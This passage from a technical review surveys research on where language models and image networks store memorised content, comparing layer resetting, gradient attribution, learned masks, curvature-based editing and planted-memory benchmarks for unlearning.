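Next, they reset one layer of a trained network at a time to its state from earlier in training. Resetting the final layers to a state from before the 30th pass through the data had little effect on accuracy on the mislabelled images, even though the network had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by that pass. The layers that mattered differed between types of network, and they also tended to matter for correctly labelled images.

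In the last of these tests, they reset one layer to its initial random weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels, even though these had not been used to retrain the layer. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to produce them. A failure to recover the labels would be harder to interpret. When they retrained one layer of a network for handwritten digits, the network gave the wrong labels for over 70% of the mislabelled images at one point, but for under 10% by the end. Training had reached a version of that layer that preserved most of the wrong labels, then moved away from it.

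Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran similar tests on text. They used 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and four language models with 12 layers each, including BERT and GPT-Neo 125M. After training the models with 15% of the labels wrong, they either retrained some layers on correct labels or swapped in layers from a model not trained on the wrong ones. Changing one layer usually reversed less than 15% as much memorisation as changing all 12 did. In the two tasks they describe in most detail, full reversal required changing 7 to 10 layers. The models' internal vectors for mislabelled texts also moved gradually across many layers from the original class towards the assigned one.

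Dankers and Titov checked their methods on models in which only two known layers could learn the wrong labels. Retraining and swapping nearly always ranked one of those two layers first. Gradients did so just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, but barely beat guessing for Pythia. The check favours retraining and swapping because, like them, it works layer by layer. In the ordinary models, gradients mostly agreed with those two methods, but Dankers and Titov advise against relying on gradients alone. They also note that they studied mislabelled texts as a group, so any one text might still depend on only a few layers.

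For memorised sequences, the main evidence comes from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. Huang, Yang and Potts trained two copies of a Pythia model on the same data, but added the sequences to be memorised to only one copy's data. The control copy still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly, so part of a recitation comes from ordinary prediction.

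They then copied internal vectors for the prompt from the memorising model into the control. Vectors from the last layer made the control produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, but no layer's vectors made it produce four memorised tokens in a row. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorised information is distributed across tokens. The result shows that the vectors for the prompt don't contain the whole passage. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because a few weights could hold the passage and supply it one token at a time, and the control doesn't have those weights.

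In another version of the experiment, which tests the weights more directly, Huang and colleagues gave one component of the control, such as a feed-forward block, the input it would have received in the memorising model. The component processed this input with the control's own weights, which had never learned the passage. In most layers, this worked more than half as well as copying the component's output from the memorising model. It worked only about 30% as well for the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4. Those components probably hold more of what the memorising model learned, which fits the gradient findings for lower layers. So recitation uses most of the model, but what training added for these passages may be less evenly spread.

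### Redundant copies

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for backups among the neurons that integrated gradients select for facts. They call a set of neurons degenerate if suppressing any part of it barely lowers the probability of the correct answer, but suppressing all of it lowers that probability a lot. The term comes from biology, where different structures can do the same job. In their illustration, a fact has ten neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2, or neurons 3, 4 and 5, has little effect, but suppressing all five makes the model lose the answer. Each neuron may also serve other facts, so deleting one that seems redundant for this fact could still damage others.

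Testing every possible set would take too long, so Chen and colleagues searched only for pairs. They took the neurons that had little effect when suppressed alone and suppressed them two at a time. They found degenerate pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and also in single-language models, so the pairs were not simply one copy of a fact per language.

However, two neurons can pass this test without being copies of each other. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and two neurons each add 3 points to the raw score of the correct one, putting it 6 points ahead. The probability of the correct answer is then 99.8%. Removing one neuron lowers it only to 95.3%, but removing both lowers it to 50%. Each neuron supplies half of the lead, and the first drop is small because of how the model converts scores into probabilities. Measuring the drop in the raw score would distinguish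 this case from real redundancy.

Maini and colleagues' retraining experiment is stronger evidence, because most layers were unnecessary for reproducing the memorised wrong labels. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing one, produces a similar result without any stored copy. None of these studies tested memorised sequences.

A memorised token can also seem independent of the prompt because the prompt contains redundant cues for it. Huang and colleagues replaced the vector of one prompt token at a time and found that many memorised tokens did not change. They infer that the model fills in these tokens by ordinary prediction, for example by closing a bracket opened earlier. That is plausible for brackets, but if two words in the prompt each give the model the same cue, replacing either one alone would also have no effect.

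### Different prompts, different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that differently worded prompts for the same fact share the neurons that hold it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this by selecting neurons separately for each wording and measuring the overlap:

consistency = (neurons selected for at least two wordings) / (neurons selected for any wording)

If several wordings select 20 different neurons between them and only one neuron recurs, the consistency is 0.05. In Llama 3 8B, three scoring methods all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. The inconsistent facts had an average consistency of about 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged less than 0.2. The share of facts that all three methods classed as inconsistent was 55% for Llama 2 7B and 42% for GPT-2.

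Noisy scores would also produce a low overlap, and agreement between the methods doesn't rule out noise, because all three are versions of integrated gradients. The researchers therefore tried erasing facts from Llama 3 8B by setting the selected neurons' weights to zero. They scored success on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Rise in perplexity |
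|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording left the model able to answer other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording worked better but seriously damaged the model. Success rates were low throughout, so the model could often still answer even the original wording.

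Under the query localisation hypothesis, neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and attention selects the neurons for each query. Suppressing the strongest attention scores for a query made its neurons much less active but had little effect on other neurons.

Many different prompts can lead a model to the same memorised sequence. Huang and colleagues applied three removal methods to GPT-Neo 125M, including Stoehr and colleagues' method of training only the high-gradient weights. They then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, moving its start or end or replacing words with similar ones. After the two methods that retrain weights, the model reproduced 22% of the passages in full from the original prompt and 56% from at least one variant. Part of the increase comes from having a thousand attempts instead of one. But the model couldn't have reproduced a passage that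 was no longer in its weights, so in many cases the methods had stopped the original prompt from producing the text while other prompts still could.

The third method, which prunes neurons, was more robust. On average, the longest match rose from 4 tokens to at most 14, though the model often produced repetitive text instead.

### Why studies name different layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the gradient studies. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself, and tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters on passages the models had memorised. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing attention in a layer from the last quarter of the model often greatly reduced recitation and barely changed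 scores on standard benchmarks. The effect was weaker in larger models. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation, but they did not test the feed-forward blocks.

| Study | Memorised content | Method | Layers that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | Passages, GPT-Neo 125M | Weight gradients | Lower |
| Eichin and colleagues | Passages, Pythia | Contributions during training | Lower |
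| Huang and colleagues | Inserted passages, Pythia 160M | Copying vectors between models | Lower, with most layers involved |
| Menta and colleagues | Passages, larger GPT-Neo and Pythia models | Bypassing attention | Last quarter |
| Dai and colleagues | Facts, BERT | Integrated gradients | Top |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | Facts, multilingual GPT | Integrated gradients | Early, middle and final |
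| Dankers and Titov | Wrong labels for texts | Retraining and swapping layers | Mostly lower, depending on the task |
| Maini and colleagues | Wrong labels for images | Rewinding and retraining layers | Depended on the network |

The task accounts for some of the disagreement. Dankers and Titov kept the models, methods and type of memorisation the same, but the important layers still varied from task to task. Later layers mattered more for tasks on which a model did better with new examples. The choice of model mattered less than the task in their study, since the four models largely agreed on how the tasks compared, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 when the researchers used retraining.

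The definition of memorisation also matters, since there is no reason to expect a wrong label, a fact and a 50-token passage to be stored in the same way. But differences in task or definition can't explain the conflict between Stoehr and colleagues and Menta and colleagues, because both studied passages recited by GPT-Neo models. Their models differed in size, but the main reason is probably that the two methods measure different things. Menta and colleagues found that bypassing attention in the early layers also stopped recitation almost completely, but it disabled nearly everything else the model could do. They therefore identified where recitation can be interrupted with little damage to the model's other abilities, which need not be where the text is stored. The late attention layers might only pass on content that the model had already retrieved.

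The benchmarks may also overstate how specific the late layers are to memorisation. As in Eichin and colleagues' ablations, exact recitation is the more sensitive measure, since several of the benchmarks only require the model to choose between given answers. Scores fell more on benchmarks of language understanding than on those of reasoning.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. *Finding NeMo* (2024) aimed to locate the neurons responsible for memorised images. Other work, which *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews, pointed to cross-attention, the part of the model that connects the image to the prompt.

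*Finding DoRI* (2025) calls this locality an illusion. It reports that pruning methods failed to remove memorised images without reducing the quality of other images. The text vectors that triggered a given image were widely scattered, and different triggers for the same image could produce quite different activity inside the model. Different pruning methods also selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. That could just mean some of the methods are poor, but the results on triggers are harder to dismiss, and they resemble the findings on differently worded facts.

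### Separating memorisation by curvature

Even if memorised content has no location among neurons or layers, it may be separable in some other way. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) look for directions in the weights, which are patterns of small changes to many weights at once. The curvature of the loss in a direction is the rate at which the gradient changes along it. When curvature is high, a small move in that direction raises the loss sharply.

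Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved in some directions. Merullo and colleagues reason that these directions differ between examples, so each has low curvature when averaged over a large body of text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 100 texts, while another has a curvature of 20 on a single text and 0 on the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.2. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove what the model uses for only a few texts.

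To estimate the average curvature, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations entering each feed-forward matrix and the gradients at its output. They divided each set into independent directions and measured its strength along each one. Combining output direction i with input direction j gives a direction in the weights, with:

curvature(i, j) ≈ (gradient strength along i) × (activation strength along j)

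In layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, they kept the directions that made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which removes the weakest directions of a matrix without using any text. The table gives the share of memorised texts that the model still reproduced exactly.

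| Method | Passages from the training corpus | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet was trained on corpus passages but not on quotations, which explains much of its weaker result on the quotations. The curvature method needed no memorised examples to choose directions, although the researchers used some to choose layers. SVD did about as well as the curvature method, so the result for this model is weak evidence that curvature in particular matters. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature method had a clearer advantage on the quotations, at 27.7% against 39.6%.

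The flat directions also serve other purposes. After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 66–74% on arithmetic and 74–86% on recalling facts without a source text. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as before the edit but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic either is memorised or needs similarly specialised directions.

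The method separates memorised text in bulk but doesn't locate any one passage. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar limit when it measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. Curvature indicated that a model had started to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

### Choosing the place during training

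Another response is to decide in advance where memorised content will go. Maini and colleagues did this with a variant of dropout. They kept some neurons in each layer always on and assigned each of the others to particular training images, turning it on only when the network was training on those images. After training, they switched off all the assigned neurons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy on the mislabelled training images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but most of the newly misclassified images were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset.

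*Gradient Routing* (2024) controls the weight updates instead. For each piece of training data, the researcher specifies which parts of the network may learn from it, and a mask blocks the gradient everywhere else. The mask doesn't affect the network's output, so every prediction still uses all the neurons.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested a version of this on a language model. Repeated texts could update only a designated group of feed-forward neurons, and all other texts could update only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a clearly higher loss on new text. Removing the designated neurons raised this loss further, and the increase grew as training went on. Although only repeated texts had updated those neurons, the rest of the model had come to depend on them because they were active throughout training.

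Their own method is closer to the dropout variant. Some neurons are shared and learn from all texts, while each repeated text also has its own set of neurons, called memorisation sinks, which are off for other texts. In ordinary training, a model learns details of a repeated text when it trains on that text and partly loses them while learning from others. The sinks are off during those other updates, so they keep what they have learned. As the sinks come to supply the details, training does less to store them in the shared neurons. The shared neurons continue to learn general patterns because these occur in many texts.

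Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text and some children's stories repeated many times. In an ordinary model, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. In a model trained with sinks, removing them closed more than half of this gap. The model then predicted new text as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained with the repeats removed.

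Because the gap did not close completely, the shared neurons probably still held part of the stories. The method also requires labels showing which texts are copies of each other, although it tolerated errors in up to 10% of the labels. It can't be applied to a model that is already trained.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested integrated gradients on ordinarily trained models. Removing the neurons with the highest scores worked very well when the memorised text was a string of random tokens, but much less well when it was a normal story. For a simplified network, they prove that training tends to store a natural text in features the network already uses for other texts. If this also holds for large models, tests on random strings will make localisation look easier than it is for books or articles.

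### The reply from small sets

Content that is spread over many layers could still depend on very few neurons. Maini and colleagues found this in the same kind of network where no single layer stood out. They used gradients to find the neuron that mattered most for one image and least for a random batch of others, set it to zero, and repeated this until the network's answer changed. In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, they removed one filter's output at a time. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The removals for mislabelled images also reduced accuracy less on the rest of the training set. The selected neurons were scattered over several layers, so resetting one layer at a time could easily miss them. Dankers and Titov's results are therefore compatible with each text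 depending on a small set of neurons.

The low count may partly reflect how fragile a wrong label is, since everything else the network has learned about the image favours the correct one. A label also contains little information. Choosing one of nine wrong labels takes about 3 bits, whereas specifying a 50-token passage takes about 200 bits for a model with a perplexity of 16. So even if five neurons are enough for a label, a passage might need more.

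Small ablations do count against complete redundancy. Eichin and colleagues stopped nearly all recitation in Pythia-1B by zeroing 0.002% of the weights. The model would have kept reciting if it had full backups of the passages that worked without those weights, so it had no such backups, at least for the prompts they used.

The results for BalancedSubnet also suggest that different memorised texts depend on partly different weights. Merullo and colleagues set it to select about 0.15% of the feed-forward weights, using passages from the training corpus. With those weights switched off, the model stopped reciting 94% of the corpus passages they tested but only 40% of the quotations. If all recitation depended on the same general mechanism, the two figures should have been much closer.

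## Do the scores find a location that is known in advance?

Nobody knows in advance where an ordinary model stores a memorised sequence, so studies of these models cannot settle whether an attribution method has found the right location. Judging one method against the neurons chosen by another is circular, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) argues, because it measures only whether the two methods agree. If both favour neurons with large activations, for example, they will agree closely and could both be wrong.

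Researchers can choose the location before the model learns the text by letting training change only certain weights. They then check whether the scores identify those weights.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built a test of this kind, called the INJ benchmark (short for "injection"). They collected 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models they used had been trained on older text, so they could not already have memorised the sentences. For each sentence, the test has five steps:

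1. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained model.
2. Choose a random 1% of the value vectors (one per neuron) in its feed-forward blocks.
3. Train only those vectors on the sentence until the loss falls below 0.05, which means a typical probability of about 95% for each token.
4. Score every neuron on the sentence and select the top 1% in each layer.
5. Calculate the recall, which is the share of the planted neurons that the selection contains.

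Selecting neurons at random would give a recall of 1%. Because the selection is as large as the planted set, a recall of 35% means that about 65% of the selected neurons are not in the planted set.

Chang and colleagues compared five scores. The first multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. The second is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, which Dai and colleagues used to search for knowledge neurons. The third, single ablation, is the rise in loss after setting that neuron alone to zero. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask over all the neurons together. The table gives the recall of each score.

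| Score | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learned mask) | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Slimming (learned mask) | 48.1% | 19.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Single ablation | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% | too slow to run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Activation size | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

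Every score did better than chance. In Pythia 2.8B, integrated gradients found almost twelve times as many planted neurons as a random choice would, but missed 88% of them. The learned masks found about three times as many as integrated gradients did.

These figures may slightly understate how well all the methods perform, since some planted neurons might not help the model recite the sentence. In Pythia 2.8B, 1% is about 3,300 neurons, which is a lot for one sentence. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 0.1% of the neurons, so that the model would be more likely to need all of them. Recall rose for every method, even though each method also selected a tenth as many neurons. In GPT-2 small, integrated gradients reached 53.5%, close to the 56.4% and 58.9% of the learned masks. But in Pythia 2.8B, integrated gradients reached only 18.0%, while both masks reached about 48%.

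In GPT-2 small, recall barely changed when Chang and colleagues used 328 sentences instead of 156, or when they planted the sentences in different neurons.

Activation size did poorly in the earlier searches for facts, but when only 0.1% of the neurons were planted, it surprisingly beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models, by 21.6% to 18.0% in the smaller one and by 34.0% to 29.3% in the larger. This is possibly because the activation-size score includes the length of the value vector, and training may have lengthened the vectors it changed. If so, the score partly reflected recent training in a few vectors, which would not help find text that a model memorised in the ordinary way.

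### Why single ablation did no better

Token rarity, low loss and other confounders can distort scores when researchers compare memorised texts with ordinary ones. Here each method scored the neurons on a single sentence, without such a comparison. Single ablation also intervenes on the model, yet it found slightly fewer planted neurons than integrated gradients did in Pythia 2.8B and only slightly more in GPT-2 small. Confounding by correlation therefore can't fully explain why gradient scores miss the right neurons.

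This is probably partly because the sentence also depends on many other neurons. To recite a definition of the Gamma variant, a model needs neurons that handle grammar, punctuation and scientific terms in any text. Zeroing one of those could easily raise the loss more than zeroing one of 3,300 planted neurons. A high score for that neuron would then be correct, because the sentence does depend on it, but the benchmark would count it as an error. Subtracting each neuron's score in the original model, which never learned the sentence, might correct for this.

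The planted neurons may also produce the memorised text jointly or compensate for one another, so that removing one has hardly any effect. Chang and colleagues think the learned masks did better because they take many neurons into account at once.

### How a learned mask works

Slimming gives each neuron a mask value m and multiplies the neuron's activation by it. All the mask values start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Training then adjusts the mask values, but not the model's weights, to minimise:

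objective = loss on the sentence + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The second term pushes every mask value towards zero, and the first counteracts this where weakening a neuron would make the model worse at predicting the sentence. λ sets the balance between them. A neuron's score is its mask value at the end of training.

Most mask values end up somewhere between 0 and 1, whereas an ablation switches a neuron completely off. Hard Concrete reduces this mismatch by making the mask values random and mostly close to 0 or 1. At each training step, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each neuron and computes:

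z = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + log m) / β)

mask value = 1.2z − 0.1, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When β is very small, the result is almost a weighted coin toss in which the neuron stays on with probability m / (1 + m), so a neuron with m = 3 would be on about three quarters of the time. Since the formula for z is smooth, training can still use gradients to adjust m. The penalty is now the expected number of neurons that are not fully off, and the score is m / (1 + m).

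A small example shows why it helps to weaken neurons together. Suppose the output is

y = min(1, a + b) + 0.05c, with a = b = c = 1

where a and b are in different layers and either is enough to produce the main part of the output. Let the mask minimise −y + 0.2 × (sum of the mask values).

| Score | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
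| Slimming | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Single ablation ranks c first, because a and b can each make up for the loss of the other. Integrated gradients gave a and b 0.5 each in the earlier version of this example, where both moved along the path together. But Chang and colleagues changed the activations of only one layer at a time, so b stayed at full strength while a moved, and the gradient was always zero. Slimming weakens all three at once. It reduces c to zero, since the penalty for keeping c is 0.2 and c contributes only 0.05. It weakens a and b only until they add up to 1, because weakening them further would reduce the output.

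Learned masks are trained to select a set of neurons that is enough to produce the text, so they can miss some copies. In the example, a strict on-off mask needs only one of a and b, so it would keep one and drop the other.

Learned masks are gradient methods too. When every mask value is 1, the gradient with respect to a mask value is the neuron's activation times the gradient with respect to that activation, which is one of the oldest attribution scores. Mask training then recomputes the gradient many times, with other neurons already weakened. The INJ results are therefore evidence against scoring each neuron once in an otherwise intact model, not against gradients in general.

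The masks were also faster. For one sequence in Pythia 6.9B, on a single GPU, Slimming took about 12 seconds and Hard Concrete about a minute. Integrated gradients took 43 minutes, because this version needs a separate path for each of 32 layers at each of 48 tokens. At 20 steps per path, that is about 31,000 gradient calculations. Single ablation took 8.5 hours.

The methods ranked in much the same order when Chang and colleagues tried to erase sequences that the models had memorised in ordinary training.

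### One ranking for masks of every size

In both mask methods, the strength of the penalty determines how many neurons survive, so a researcher who wants a smaller set usually has to train another mask. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one ranking that works for sets of every size. Their method gives each of the model's N components a score s, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

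1. Choose a random budget k between 1 and N − 1.
2. Set each component's mask value to σ(s + c), where c is the number that makes all the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model on a prompt, mixing each component's own activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt. The mask value is the share of its own activation that the component keeps.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Every mask value rises with the budget, so the components in a small set also belong to the larger sets. No penalty is needed because the budget already limits how much the model can keep.

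Arora and colleagues prove that this procedure is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start, all the scores are equal, so every mask value is t = k/N. The first step of plain gradient descent then changes a component's score in proportion to:

t(1 − t) × (effect of this component at t − average effect of all components at t)

The effect at t is the component's gradient multiplied by the difference between its two activations, calculated with every component mixed in the same proportion. Because the budget is random, t is also random, and averaging over t is the same as integrating along a path from the contrasting prompt to the actual one. In expectation, the scores after one step are therefore integrated gradients with the average subtracted and the middle of the path weighted most heavily. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the ranking, and a different distribution of budgets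 makes the weighting even. The match is very close when the model has many components.

So integrated gradients in effect give the initial ranking, which further training revises. Later training steps measure each component while those with low scores are mostly replaced, which a single pass of integrated gradients never does. The proof applies to plain gradient descent, but Arora and colleagues mainly use Adam. With Adam's standard settings, the first step depends only on how often a component's effect is above average, not on how large the effect is. The final scores are neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem for attribution doesn't apply to them.

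The method leads the public ranking for *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The tasks include simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two named people a sentence should end with. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked connections between components, replaces the rest with their values on a contrasting prompt, and calculates:

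faithfulness = (preference of circuit − preference of empty circuit) / (preference of full model − preference of empty circuit)

The preference is the raw score of the correct answer minus that of the contrasting one. *MIB* measures faithfulness for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and the final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

A score of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the full model did. This can happen because a circuit can leave out components that work against the correct answer. A method can therefore score well by separating helpful components from opposing ones, rather than by finding a known location. The score also depends mostly on large circuits, since those with more than half of the connections account for half of the range. Arora and colleagues raise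 both problems and add a measure of how often small circuits still favour the correct answer. Integrated gradients did about as well as their method on that measure for some kinds of component.

### A test that the learned mask did not win

*MIB* also includes one test with a known answer. It trained a model to do the task with the two names using a circuit specified in advance, then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance is 0.5.

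| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Patching one connection at a time | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, changing the input | 0.71 |
| Single gradient | 0.73 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients, changing the activations | 0.81 |

The random ranking scored 0.06 away from the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The learned mask had no clear advantage over gradients here. Surprisingly, actual patching did worse than chance, although gradient scores are meant to approximate it. Patching was so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples, which may have lowered its score. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many.

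This test and INJ differ in several ways that could explain why masks did best in only one of them. *MIB* ranks connections instead of neurons and uses a contrasting prompt as the baseline instead of zero. Its behaviour is also choosing a single name, which a few components can produce, whereas INJ spreads a whole sentence over hundreds or thousands of neurons. Integrated gradients may do well enough when a few components produce most of the behaviour. That would also fit their good result in GPT-2 small when the sentence was planted in only 0.1% of the neurons. Neither test covers enough models and tasks to confirm this explanation.

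### Planting personal data in chosen weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted much more information in each model to test unlearning methods. They continued training OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, much as in gradient routing, while ordinary text could change all of them. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers from planting.

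This is closer to ordinary training than INJ, where the model learns one sentence by itself. It also selects individual weights instead of whole neurons. Boglioni and colleagues would have preferred smaller groups, but neither model memorised enough of the data when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. Even with 5%, the models memorised less than they did when training could change every weight.

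The researchers then tried to make the models forget the people in three of the groups and remember those in the other three. For each unlearning method, they calculated the probability that a random weight from the three groups to be forgotten had changed more than a random weight from elsewhere. They call this probability localisation precision, and its chance level is again 0.5. They tried several definitions of "changed more", such as whether the method had reversed the change made during planting, and reported the most favourable result for each method.

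They tested three existing methods:

- AlphaEdit edits the feed-forward matrices of a few layers, chosen because earlier work linked such layers to facts.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept call for different changes, and updates only those modules.
- SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less probable and can change any weight.

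For comparison, a fourth method, OracleGrad, was given the true location. It raises the loss on the unwanted data and lowers it on the data to be kept, but changes only the planted weights. The table gives the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Localisation precision | Unwanted tokens still correct | Tokens to keep still correct | Probability of the answers to keep |
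|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 4.5% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | 1.7% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The existing methods changed the planted weights hardly any more than other weights. Their precision was between 0.500 and 0.516 for all four kinds of data and both models. OracleGrad's precision was high only because it was restricted to the planted weights, but it removed almost all of the email addresses and left the model's other answers intact. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the email addresses with SimNPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 28.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

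Knowing the location also made the removal of email addresses more durable. Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the edited models on other people's data, then prompted them up to 200 times for each removed address. The models produced many of the addresses again after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did.

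It is hard to say how much of OracleGrad's success came from being given the location, because it also used a different training objective from SimNPO. A fairer comparison would apply OracleGrad's objective to a random set of weights of the same size. Other weights might also work. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled experiments that effective unlearning does not strictly require changing one particular set of weights. In the 7-billion-parameter model, MemFlex had a precision of 0.500 but left 1.6% of the email tokens correct, the same as OracleGrad. A method can therefore stop a model from giving an answer without finding where the answer is stored.

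### What LACUNA leaves untested

LACUNA measures where unlearning methods change a model and does not test attribution scores directly. The closest it comes to such a test is MemFlex, a method that uses gradients to decide where to act. But MemFlex chooses whole modules, and the planted weights are scattered at random, so every module contains roughly the same share of them and no choice of modules could have done better than chance. A method could succeed only by picking out the right weights within a module, and LACUNA reports no sign that MemFlex did this. MemFlex's low precision is therefore weak evidence about how well a gradient score for each individual weight would do.

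SimNPO uses gradients to update every weight, and its precision was very slightly above chance. But its updates accumulated over 200 passes through the data, so they are a poor substitute for the model's gradients before unlearning. A researcher could test those gradients directly on the released models by computing the gradient of the loss on a planted answer and checking whether the planted weights rank above the rest. Researchers could test learned masks in the same way.

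### Do planted memories resemble natural ones?

Researchers choose where to plant a memory, and the model might have stored it elsewhere. In ordinary training, a text can change any weight, and Ghosal and colleagues' analysis of a simplified network suggests that natural text tends to be stored in features the network already uses for other texts. This overlap makes it hard to distinguish a neuron that holds a passage from one that the model uses for text in general. Planting removes some of the overlap, particularly in LACUNA, where the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept never share planted weights. Natural memories could therefore be harder to find than these tests suggest.

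Planted memories could also be easier to find in some respects, because random planting may force a model to use neurons that are badly suited to the text and to spread the text over more of them than it otherwise would. INJ also confines both the memory and the search to feed-forward neurons, so its recall figures don't measure how well a method would find content stored in attention heads.

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the planted weights look artificial by training a classifier to recognise them from their statistical distribution. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.485 compared with 0.438. So the planted weights don't look obviously different from the others, although they could still behave differently.

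In preliminary tests, the models also memorised the data about equally well whether each group had scattered individual weights or whole attention heads and neurons chosen at random. This suggests that a model can store personal data almost anywhere, as long as training can change enough weights. These results are evidence that memorised content can have a definite location, but not that it has one when training can change every weight. Boglioni and colleagues doubt that it does. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to particular weights from the start than to look for it afterwards.

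## Does changing the located part remove only that content?

Researchers know where planted memories are stored, but the text people want to remove from real models was memorised during ordinary training, so its location is unknown. For such text, researchers can only test an attribution method by changing the part it identifies and observing the effect. If the method is right, the model should stop reproducing the target passage, still reproduce other memorised passages, and predict ordinary text as well as before.

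Testing the other memorised passages is an essential control, because a change that disrupts recitation in general would also remove the target, perhaps with little effect on ordinary text. This may have happened in Eichin and colleagues' ablations.

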